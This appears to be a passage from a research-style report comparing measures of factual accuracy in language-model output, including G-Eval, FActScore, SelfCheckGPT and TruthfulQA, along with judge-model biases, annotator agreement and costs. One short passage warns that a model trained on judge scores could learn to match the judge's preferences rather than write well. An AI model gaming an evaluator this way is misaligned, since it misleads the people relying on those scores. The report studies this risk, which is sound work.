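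However, the QAGS result tests only part of the method. In the prompt that Liu and colleagues print for it, they simply ask whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency and give no evaluation steps. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, GPT-4 reached 0.643 on the same summaries without any scoring criteria, and 0.703 with criteria it had drafted from human-rated examples. Well-written criteria may therefore help more than G-Eval's own additions, but drafting them this way requires collecting human ratings first.

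On Topical-Chat's 360 replies, G-Eval's average correlation with human ratings was almost the same with GPT-4 as the judge (0.588) as with GPT-3.5 (0.585). GPT-3.5 did slightly better on groundedness (0.567 against 0.551).

### Replications

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested the self-written steps again, with ChatGPT as the judge model. They also tried asking it to explain its rating. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings in SummEval:

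| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps, rating only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, rating only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, rating and then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis and then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

On SummEval, G-Eval's generated evaluation steps raised the correlation with human ratings for three criteria and lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they did not significantly change the correlation for three criteria and lowered it for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee did not find this surprising, because the steps often only paraphrase the criterion.

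Asking for an explanation helped more, even when the explanation came after the rating and so could not have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model picks a rating that is easier to defend when it has to explain it, though they did not test this. Explanations also made the ratings less sensitive to temperature. When it fell from 1 to 0.3, G-Eval's correlation for coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.356, while the correlation for ratings followed by an explanation barely changed.

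Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the published GPT-4 correlations either, even using the code and model responses that Liu and colleagues had released. They found that the fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5, and that the published fluency result did not use evaluation steps. This omission undermines the original claim that the steps are especially useful for fluency.

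Judge models are often tested under different conditions from the human raters they are compared with. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared three papers that had tested judge models on SummEval's fluency ratings. One gave the judge model the original definition but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder, another gave no definition, and the third wrote its own. The human raters were also shown five summaries side by side, while the judge models were given one or two at a time.

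In 2026, Haldar and colleagues kept G-Eval's form and weighting but used their own scoring guide and rounded the final score to a whole number. They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls when one rater is consistently harsher than the other.

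| Judge model | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.500 | −0.419 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.521 | 0.590 | −0.106 |

Agreement on consistency was reasonable, but agreement on fluency was worse than chance. This may be partly because the scoring guide penalised formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Untrained human raters also did worse than chance on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the models' internal activations, and these reached between 0.42 and 0.60. The models' activations therefore contained usable information about fluency that their ratings did not reflect.

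All these tests use SummEval, whose summaries came from systems that are older than today's language models and made more obvious mistakes. Agreement with human ratings on those summaries may not carry over to polished text whose only error is a wrong date.

### Authorship, length and tone

Liu and colleagues also checked whether G-Eval favours text written by language models. They used pairs of news summaries that people had already compared, with one summary in each pair by a freelance writer and the other by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores, even in pairs where people had preferred the human summary. The gaps were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4.

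The annotators who compared the summaries barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07. Many of the "human summary is better" verdicts could have gone the other way with different annotators, so the finding is only weak evidence that GPT-4 misjudged particular summaries. But it does suggest that GPT-4 consistently favoured machine-written text where people had no stable preference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply the same quality criteria when it writes and when it judges.

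Later studies compared how models judge their own output with how they judge other models' output. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on one set of prompts, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 per cent below other judges' ratings to 90 per cent above them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judge models still favoured their own output when they scored it against a detailed written rubric, and the bias was stronger when they recognised the output as theirs.

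Judge models also differ in their preferences about length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that three judge models preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was longer because it was complete. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that padding still influences stronger judge models, but less than it influences weaker ones.

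Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested recent judge models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model chose between a better and a worse answer before and after a change that should not have affected its choice. The old bias towards long answers had reversed, and all five 2026 models penalised padding. They reacted to emotional language and invented citations at least as strongly as the 2024 models did. On maths and science questions, padding and emotional rewrites lowered accuracy from 94 to 77 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97 to 84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

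Both answers to those questions were correct and differed only in clarity, so the test shows that style affects verdicts but doesn't show whether it hides factual errors. The emotional rewrites may also have made the better answer less clear. Because the models compared two answers, the size of the effect on G-Eval's ratings of single answers is unknown.

A confident tone can distort factual ratings more directly. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes answers that score high despite a subtle mistake because they state it confidently. The Ellison answer fits this description because it states the false date and the invented prize as confidently as her birthplace.

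Judge models can also miss changes that should change their verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one language model wrote two replies for each criterion, one that satisfied it and one that violated it, and a 7-billion-parameter judge model assessed each reply separately. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7 per cent of the 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8 per cent, and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. The criteria were not limited to facts, and a larger model would probably do better.

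These errors can compound if developers use the ratings to improve a model. Liu and colleagues warned that a model trained on G-Eval scores could learn to match the judge model's preferences instead of learning to write well. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem without any training. They had models revise their answers to satisfy a list of requirements, using feedback from a judge model that was not given the list. The share of requirements met fell from 84 to 70 per cent, whereas simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87 per cent. On question answering, feedback from a judge model given the question but not the source also made the answers worse.

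### What "a G-Eval score" means in current software

Most people now encounter G-Eval as a feature of evaluation software. DeepEval, an open-source library, offers it as a metric and lets users write their own criterion, and Datadog's *DeepEval Evaluations* explains how to run it inside a commercial monitoring product. DeepEval lists answer correctness, coherence, tone and safety among the most common uses. The term "G-Eval score" therefore identifies the scoring method without specifying which quality of the text was scored.

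Confident AI's version also changes the procedure. The judge model gives a rating from 0 to 10, and the software weights the ratings by probability and divides the result by 10, so scores run from 0 to 1. Users can write the evaluation steps themselves instead of having the judge model write them.

DeepEval's example of a "Correctness" metric checks whether an answer is factually correct "based on the expected output", which is a reference answer supplied by the user. One of its steps is to check whether the answer contradicts that reference. If the reference included only the facts that Mara Ellison designed the Harbour Library and that it opened in 1968, this step would catch the wrong date but not the medal, because nothing in the reference contradicts it. To catch both, the user would need to supply the full page and have the metric check for unsupported statements as well as contradicted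 ones.

Confident AI also advertises that scores vary by only about 0.02 over ten or more runs, although its earlier documentation warns that the metric is not deterministic. As with SelfCheckGPT, results that agree across runs can still be wrong.

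## How far the measures agree with human judges

Four of the five measures have a headline figure for agreement with people. FActScore has an error of under 2 per cent, SelfCheckGPT a correlation of 0.78, TruthfulQA's GPT-judge an accuracy of 90 to 96 per cent, and G-Eval a correlation of 0.51. These figures can't rank the measures, because they differ in almost every respect:

| Measure | What one data point is | Statistic | Result with no skill | What the humans decided |
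|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | A subject model's average over its biographies | Gap between two averages | 7.5 to 21.5 points, by tossing a coin for each fact | Whether Wikipedia supports each fact |
| SelfCheckGPT | One GPT-3 passage | Pearson correlation | About 0 | Whether each sentence is accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate |
| GPT-judge | One short answer | Accuracy | At least 50%, and up to 94%, by giving every answer the same label | Whether the answer asserts anything false |
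| G-Eval | One news summary, ranked against others of the same article | Spearman correlation, averaged over four criteria | About 0 | How good the summary is on each criterion |

The FEVER score has no row because it already measures agreement with the labels and evidence that human annotators provided. The remaining question is how good those annotations are.

Even the two correlations aren't comparable. SelfCheckGPT's covers passages that range from accurate to entirely invented, while G-Eval's covers summaries of a single article at a time. A wider range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose a metric's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the human scores have a standard deviation of σ, then

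correlation = σ / √(σ² + 0.25²).

This gives 0.77 when σ is 0.3 and 0.37 when σ is 0.1, although the metric is equally accurate in both cases.

The choice of statistic can also affect how well a metric seems to agree with human judges. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), people rated whether summaries from two correction methods were factual and on topic. Their average ratings for the two methods were 0.68 and 0.54, and G-Eval's were 0.65 and 0.52. In *FinGrAct* (2025), G-Eval rated how actionable explanations of fact-checking verdicts were, and its Pearson correlation with human ratings was only 0.147. The two papers used different texts and criteria, but the first result also compares averages, while the second compares individual ratings.

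### Self-checking on FActScore's biographies

Two experiments allow a fairer comparison, because in each one the researchers tried the rival approach on their own human-labelled biographies.

Min and colleagues adapted self-checking to atomic facts. A judge model read each fact alongside several other answers from the same subject model, decided whether each answer supported the fact, and went with the majority. The judge was an instruction-trained LLAMA with 7 billion parameters. They used the same judge with other evidence, so the differences come mainly from what it had to read:

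| Evidence for the judge | InstructGPT, F1 on unsupported facts | ChatGPT, F1 on unsupported facts | InstructGPT, average F1 | ChatGPT, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reject every fact) | 71.4 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| The fact alone | 61.2 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| Other answers from the same model | 66.0 | 48.4 | 68.0 | 61.9 |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 78.7 | 61.9 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| Passages plus the word check | 83.2 | 70.5 | – | – |

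The paper gives the last two columns the same name as the first two, but their numbers fit an average of F1 on supported facts and F1 on unsupported ones. Rejecting every fact, for example, scores half as much under this average as it would under F1 on unsupported facts alone.

When scored only on unsupported facts, self-checking did worse than rejecting everything. Rejecting everything catches every unsupported fact, so it is hard to beat on this score, but it is useless in practice. Average F1 is more informative. Compared with judging each fact on its own, consulting the model's other answers raised average F1 by 10.7 points for InstructGPT and 6.6 for ChatGPT, so those answers contained useful evidence. Consulting Wikipedia passages raised it by 21.6 and 16.1 points, at least twice as much.

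The test favoured retrieval in one respect, because the annotators had labelled the facts by searching Wikipedia. A true fact missing from Wikipedia counted as unsupported, so self-checking was marked wrong for accepting it. The judge was also weak. Manakul and colleagues had found that LLaMA could not reliably compare sentences with samples, although the version here had extra training. Taking the majority also discards information, since a fact that three of five answers support gets the same verdict as one that all five support.

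The comparison could not include self-checking for PerplexityAI, because the method needs answers to a repeated prompt to vary and PerplexityAI's varied too little.

### Wikipedia in place of repeated answers

Manakul and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They kept SelfCheckGPT's scoring but replaced the 20 sampled answers with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. Each cell shows the result with samples and then with the paragraph:

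| Variant | Finding inaccurate sentences (AUC-PR) | Finding badly inaccurate sentences in partly true passages (AUC-PR) | Correlation for passages (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 93.42 → 93.59 | 53.19 → 65.26 | 78.32 → 85.90 |
| Natural language inference | 92.50 → 91.18 | 45.17 → 48.14 | 74.14 → 78.84 |
| Question answering | 84.26 → 84.18 | 40.06 → 45.40 | 61.07 → 57.26 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 → 81.32 | 45.96 → 40.62 | 58.18 → 58.71 |
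| Rarest single word | 85.63 → 80.43 | 41.04 → 31.47 | 64.71 → 28.67 |

The first column is weak evidence that a model's own answers are as good as an encyclopaedia for checking its claims, because even a random ranking scores 72.96 on this easy task. On the harder task in the second column, the prompt variant covered a third of the distance from chance to a perfect score when it used samples of the model's answers, and half when it used the encyclopaedia paragraph.

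Only the two variants that judge whether one text supports another improved clearly on passages. The single-word variant did much worse because it relies on word counts, and one paragraph has too few words for that.

This experiment also favored checking against a reference. The program received the right paragraph without having to search for it, and Manakul and colleagues had chosen articles with long first paragraphs. But even a long paragraph leaves out many true details that a GPT-3 biography might include.

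### Whether better-known people explain the difference

Min and colleagues concluded that self-checking does much worse than retrieval, but they read the SelfCheckGPT results as showing that the two perform similarly. They think the results differ because the SelfCheckGPT biographies probably cover better-known people.

The sampling gives this some support. Min and colleagues chose people evenly from five levels of fame, while Manakul and colleagues excluded very obscure subjects by choosing those whose articles had long first paragraphs. But paragraph length is only a rough sign of fame, and GPT-3 must have lacked good information on some of these subjects, since 32 of its 238 passages were entirely made up.

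The FActScore and SelfCheckGPT papers used the same version of the model, which the first calls InstructGPT and the second calls GPT-3. In the FActScore set, 42.5 per cent of its facts were supported, and in the SelfCheckGPT set, 27 per cent of its sentences were accurate. These figures don't show which set of people was harder to write about, because one counts facts and the other counts sentences. InstructGPT averaged about four facts per sentence, and one wrong fact makes a whole sentence inaccurate.

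It is also unclear whether self-checking should work better for famous people, since a model's inventions may vary most when it knows nothing about someone. But self-checking can miss a false guess that the model makes every time. In Min and colleagues' test, it accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. They attribute the error to the association between his name and a nationality. The judge model made the same mistake even when given retrieved passages, so evidence doesn't always correct such a guess.

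Differences in method could explain the conflict as much as fame does. The SelfCheckGPT paper got its best results with ChatGPT as the judge, and it measured how well the scores ranked sentences instead of requiring a yes or no for each fact. The conflict is also smaller than Min and colleagues suggest, because Wikipedia clearly helped in both papers once the task was hard. Comparing self-checking across the five levels of fame in their data would test their explanation directly.

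### Later tests on shared labels

*RefChecker* (2024) compares several methods on seven models' answers to 300 prompts, 2,100 answers in all. The models answered a third of the prompts from memory, a third with search results, and a third with a reliable document. Annotators labelled about 11,000 claims from the answers. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each method's hallucination rate for an answer and the rate from the human labels. FacTool is another program that splits answers into claims and checks them.

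| Method | From memory | With search results | With a reliable document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| FActScore | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FacTool | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| RefChecker, with Claude 2 and GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human judgments is about half the 0.78 reported in its own paper, although both figures are Pearson correlations for whole answers. FActScore correlated better with human judgments than SelfCheckGPT when models answered from memory, and worse when they had a text to work from. FActScore's advantage on answers from memory is small, and it almost disappears by Spearman correlation (0.46 against 0.43).

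RefChecker's large lead calls for some caution, because the annotators labelled claims in the format that RefChecker uses. Its best version also relied on two of the strongest models of the time.

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, tested FActScore's and FacTool's ways of judging claims on 661 claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Ten people with experience of fact-checking labelled the claims in pairs and discussed their disagreements. The table shows F1 on the false claims:

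| Checker | With Wikipedia | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained LLAMA | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity.ai | – | 0.53 |
| GPT-4, in Wang and colleagues' own system | – | 0.63 |
| Marking every claim false | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Compared with a baseline of rejecting every claim, LLAMA with Wikipedia passages did better on the new claims than on ChatGPT's biographies, although its score was much lower. It had scored 61.9 on the biographies, which is 0.62 on this scale, while the baseline scored 0.58. On the new claims, the baseline scored 0.33.

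The way Wang and colleagues chose the answers also affects these results. Some came from users' reports of hallucinations and from the team's own questions. For the rest, they took about 1,100 answers and kept only those with an automatic FActScore below 0.2. They labelled 55 of these and found errors in only 24. A very low score for one answer can therefore be wrong, but this isn't FActScore's usual rate of false alarms, because selecting the lowest scores also selects the checker's worst mistakes. This selection also makes the collection unusually hard for similar checkers.

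Missing evidence probably caused many of those false alarms. With only the passages that the search program had found, the annotators could not settle a third of all the claims. After searching by hand, they judged 125 of those 222 claims true and 76 false, and left 21 undecided.

*MiniCheck* tests the checking step alone by supplying the document. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Across 18 checkers, average balanced accuracy ranged from 61.0 per cent to 75.3 per cent, with GPT-4 the highest. The choice of text can matter more than the choice of checker, since GPT-4's own accuracy ranged twice as widely across the datasets, from 59.2 per cent on ExpertQA to 87.8 on REVEAL. No checker scored above 60 per cent on ExpertQA, where chance is 50.

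A poor checker of single claims may still rank systems well. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared checkers' rankings of systems by error rate with human rankings, using six collections from a later version of LLM-AggreFact. On ExpertQA, the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with the human ranking, although its balanced accuracy there was only 57.4 per cent in the original study. If the ranking covered six systems, as the reported values suggest, MiniCheck put only one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Its tau averaged 0.69 over all six collections, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo.

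Future comparisons could also use *OpenFactCheck* (2024), which combines Factcheck-Bench with three more sets of human labels (FELM-WK, FacTool-QA and HaluEval) and scores fact-checking systems on their final verdicts.

### What the annotators were asked

Human verdicts depend on what annotators are asked. Min and colleagues first asked whether a fact was relevant and then whether Wikipedia supported it. Manakul and colleagues asked about whole sentences. They counted a sentence as badly inaccurate if it was entirely made up and unrelated to the topic, and as slightly inaccurate if it was related to the topic but partly wrong.

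The claim that Mara Ellison won the Northern Medal in 1980 contains two unsupported facts under the first scheme. It is hard to classify under the second because it is entirely made up but clearly related to the topic. The TruthfulQA raters would mark down the whole answer for containing false statements. A metric could match one group of annotators perfectly and still disagree with the others.

Annotators also disagree when they answer the same question. Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed on about 9 per cent of facts. Of these disagreements, 70 per cent concerned debatable facts and 21 per cent were plain mistakes, so roughly six facts in a hundred were debatable and two involved a mistake. One debatable case was whether the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut in March 2018. The Wikipedia text that Min and colleagues quote gives 16 March as the date England called him up and the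 second Test, in Christchurch, as his debut, but it doesn't date that match. One plain mistake concerned whether Leach is a left-handed batsman, a fact that appears on Wikipedia only in a table on the England team's page.

Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that a label is right. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of the PerplexityAI facts labelled "not supported", they found three wrong labels, typically because the evidence was on another page. These mistakes matter when judging single facts but have little effect on averages. Annotators labelled only 11.1 per cent of PerplexityAI's output "not supported", so correcting a tenth of those labels would raise its FActScore by about one point. That is too little to explain the 9.9-point error of the automatic version that used LLAMA with the word check.

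### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any metric can appear to do. Suppose two people each give the wrong yes-or-no label with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If annotators err independently and at the same rate, the 91 per cent agreement in Min and colleagues' study implies that each is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. A perfect metric would then agree with one annotator about 95 per cent of the time.

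The ceiling can be much lower on similar material. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on only 73 per cent. The formula gives an *e* of about 0.16, so a perfect metric would agree with each student only 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano agreed with them 76.5 and 77.0 per cent of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. If its mistakes were independent of theirs, it would have been right about 89 per cent of the time, more often than either student. But people and models can misread ambiguous claims in the same way, so its true accuracy could be lower.

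Agreement between annotators can also vary by discipline. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which annotators judged whether claims from different disciplines were supported. Their kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. In the arts and humanities, they gave the same label 73 per cent of the time, but those figures imply that they would have agreed about 71 per cent of the time by chance. Comparing a metric with such labels would therefore show little about how good the metric is.

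Across all disciplines in that study, VeriScore's kappa with the annotators was 0.27, close to the 0.30 among the annotators themselves. VeriScore agreed with them better than an open version of FActScore did, but that could be because the annotators mainly used the search results that VeriScore had found. Sharing Wikipedia with the annotators could similarly have helped retrieval in Min and colleagues' test.

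*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tries to clean the human labels by reviewing examples where a model's verdict differs from the label, correcting mistakes and moving ambiguous cases into a separate collection. This takes much less work than reviewing every example, but it misses any mistake that the models share with the annotators. It could also make models look somewhat better than a full review would, because every correction starts from a disagreement with a model.

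The alternative is to replace human labels with an automatic standard, but the choice of standard can greatly change the results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests methods for detecting wrong answers to short questions, first using ROUGE to decide which answers were wrong and then using a judge model. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On one set of questions answered by a Mistral model, the AUROC of a method based on word probabilities fell from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with the judge model. (This is a drop of 31 per cent. The paper gives 45.9 per cent because it divides by the lower figure.) The AUROC of semantic entropy, the tested method closest to SelfCheckGPT, changed less. Averaged over three sets of questions, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama.

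The judge model was a better standard than ROUGE. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, with a kappa of 0.799 between them. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so neither figure applies to ordinary answers.

### Where the measures converge and diverge

The measures are most likely to agree when a text is wrong throughout and the source covers its subject well. If a model invents a different career for someone each time it is asked, its answers conflict with one another and with the encyclopaedia, so SelfCheckGPT and FActScore should both give poor scores. The two metrics differ on a single wrong date that the model always repeats, and on a true detail that the source leaves out.

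The measures can diverge when they use different sources. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, VeriScore and the open version of FActScore correlated only weakly, although both split text into claims and count the supported ones. When the task is to summarise a supplied document, G-Eval's consistency rating, unlike its fluency rating, comes close to these measures because a checker can use that document as its source.

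Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found mostly weak correlations between six types of hallucination metric on dialogue and question answering. The six did not include SelfCheckGPT or FActScore, but they did include a GPT-4 judge and UniEval, the evaluator that came closest to G-Eval on news summaries. On average, UniEval's consistency score matched human labels for dialogue and question answering no better than chance. The GPT-4 judge was the most reliable across the datasets, though not the best on every one.

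Some of the apparent agreement was also misleading. On two collections of dialogue, UniEval and a metric based on BERTScore gave the same correct labels for over 80 per cent of the replies. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both metrics labelled every reply a hallucination, which was usually correct because most of the replies in those collections were hallucinations.

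## Choosing between fact-checking and text-quality measures

The choice of measure depends mostly on what the evaluator can check the text against. That could be a trusted source, a document the model received, a prepared list of answers, or only the model's other answers.

| Question | Measure | What the score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fact-checking program reach the right verdict and find the evidence? | FEVER score, or the AVeriTeC score for real claims and web evidence | That the program used the evidence, or that any model writes accurately |
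| How much of a model's long factual writing does a source support? | FActScore or a successor such as VeriScore | That the answers are complete, or that the unsupported facts are false |
| Which sentences need a second look when no source covers the subject? | SelfCheckGPT | That the other sentences are true |
| Does a model repeat popular misconceptions? | TruthfulQA | That it will not invent facts about obscure subjects |
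| Is a summary or reply clear, relevant and faithful to its input? | G-Eval, one criterion at a time | That the text is true |

A text can get a high G-Eval rating and still be inaccurate. Even the consistency rating only measures whether the text agrees with the document given to the judge model.

FActScore also has limits that a better judge model would not remove. Min and colleagues advise against using it where the facts are nuanced or debatable, or where the source often contradicts itself. They also doubt that it suits human writing intended to deceive, since a writer can mislead with only true statements.

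### What the checks cost

The table compares the number of calls to a judge model. The SelfCheckGPT and FActScore rows use the average lengths in the original studies.

| Check | Calls to the judge model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, 8 sentences and 20 samples | 160 | 20 extra answers |
| The same with 4 samples | 32 | 4 extra answers |
| FActScore, one ChatGPT biography | About 35 | 8 calls to split the sentences, 35 searches |
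| G-Eval, one text on four criteria | 4, or 80 ratings if the judge's probabilities are unavailable | The source document, for consistency |
| TruthfulQA, all written answers | 817, or 1,634 with informativeness | 817 answers |

The FEVER score needs no judge model, because its cost lies in the human labels. The same is true of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions.

SelfCheckGPT makes more than four times as many calls as FActScore, but FActScore's calls are longer, and providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Each SelfCheckGPT call includes one sample of about 185 tokens, so 160 calls contain about 30,000 tokens of samples. FActScore gives the judge five passages of up to 256 tokens for each fact, or as many as 45,000 tokens for 35 facts. At ChatGPT's 2023 price, that was about 6 cents for SelfCheckGPT and up to 9 cents for FActScore, before adding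 the instructions and the statements themselves.

The choice of judge model affected cost more than the choice of method. Manakul and colleagues estimated that checking all 238 passages cost about $20 with ChatGPT (8 cents per passage) and $200 with GPT-3 (84 cents per passage). Generating the 20 samples with GPT-3 would have added about 7 cents per passage. Prices have changed, but the token counts still give a rough basis for comparison. Human checking, at $4 per biography, cost far more than either method.

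Two easy ways to make SelfCheckGPT cheaper are to use four samples instead of twenty, which cuts the calls by four fifths, and to use the inference variant, which Manakul and colleagues suggest may be the most practical choice. In their results, though, ChatGPT with four samples did slightly better than the inference variant with twenty.

### What laboratories report now

Laboratories usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested it. The cards from OpenAI, a leading laboratory, show that it has moved away from the five measures. The only part of them used in the hallucination section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is FActScore's set of prompts. The corresponding sections of the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, from July and September 2026, use none of the five.

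#### Long answers

To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI combined FActScore's requests for biographies with LongFact's requests for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser and marked each one true, false or unsure. A biography with 35 claims would need one call to list them and four to check them, although each of the four could involve many searches.

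GPT-5-thinking, the family's main reasoning model, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without web access. These results are error rates based on checking claims against the web instead of Wikipedia, so they are not FActScores, even for the biographies. If only claims marked "false" count as errors, a claim the judge was unsure about, such as the one about Mara Ellison's medal, would lower the model's FActScore but not raise its error count.

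#### Short questions

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, contains 4,326 questions that each have one short, checkable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it because older trivia tests had become too easy, and acknowledged that better short answers might not mean better long ones. OpenAI reported these results without web access:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
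|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The last column is the remainder, which should be the questions the model declined to answer. o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers because it nearly always guesses. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51.

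Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filters and corrects the questions, leaving 1,000, and improves the instructions for the judge model. It tests how well a model recalls facts from its training, so evaluators should run it without search tools.

#### The FACTS benchmarks

FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Cheng and colleagues' FACTS Leaderboard, uses questions that reflect what many users want to know. Wikipedia supports the answers, which should not change over time. In the 2025 results, o3 scored 57.1 per cent.

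Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that models found difficult so, as with TruthfulQA, a model would probably score higher on ordinary questions.

#### Real conversations

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A judge model with web access looked for major and minor errors. The figures come from a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

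| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Reporting errors per claim alongside the number of correct claims is more useful than reporting a single score. GPT-5-thinking made about a third as many errors per claim as o3 while giving nearly as many correct claims. GPT-5-main, the faster model, made fewer errors than GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct claims per answer.

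The judge is the weak point because it agreed with human reviewers on only 75 per cent of claims. The 25 per cent disagreement rate is more than five times the error rate reported for GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to be right about errors that people had missed. This is reassuring about its ability to find errors, but its mistakes could still account for small differences between models.

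Later figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covers GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. According to the website Aigazine, the new card lists an error rate of 0.8 per cent of claims for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with at least one major error in 5.8 per cent of answers. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1 and 7.3 per cent. Compared with the August figures for the same model, its error rate for claims is about 75 per cent lower, but its share of answers with a major error is about 50 per cent higher. The test, the model version or the definition of an error must have changed, so models are comparable only within one card.

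#### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use harder cases than its earlier cards, drawn from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. They measure how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) lists the same test for GPT-6.1 Terra.

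OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations will be much higher than in normal use. The selection could also favour new models. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the second will look much better on a test built from the first model's mistakes. The test also misses errors that users don't notice, and few would notice a wrong opening date for a library.

Less information is available about other laboratories. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing separate tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations", and tests of whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. TruthfulQA is still used in research papers, such as the 2026 comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek models discussed earlier.

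### A medical question-answering service

Suppose a clinic runs a service that answers patients' questions from guidelines its doctors trust. Because the answers can be checked against the guidelines, the main measure should be the share of claims the guidelines support. This is the approach FActScore takes, but the guidelines should replace Wikipedia as the source, and the method for splitting answers into claims should be designed for medical answers.

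The clinic should count contradicted claims separately from unmentioned ones because they need different fixes. If a dose contradicts the guidelines, the model used them incorrectly or didn't use them at all. A claim marked as unmentioned may have come from the model's training rather than the guidelines, or the checker's search may have missed the right page.

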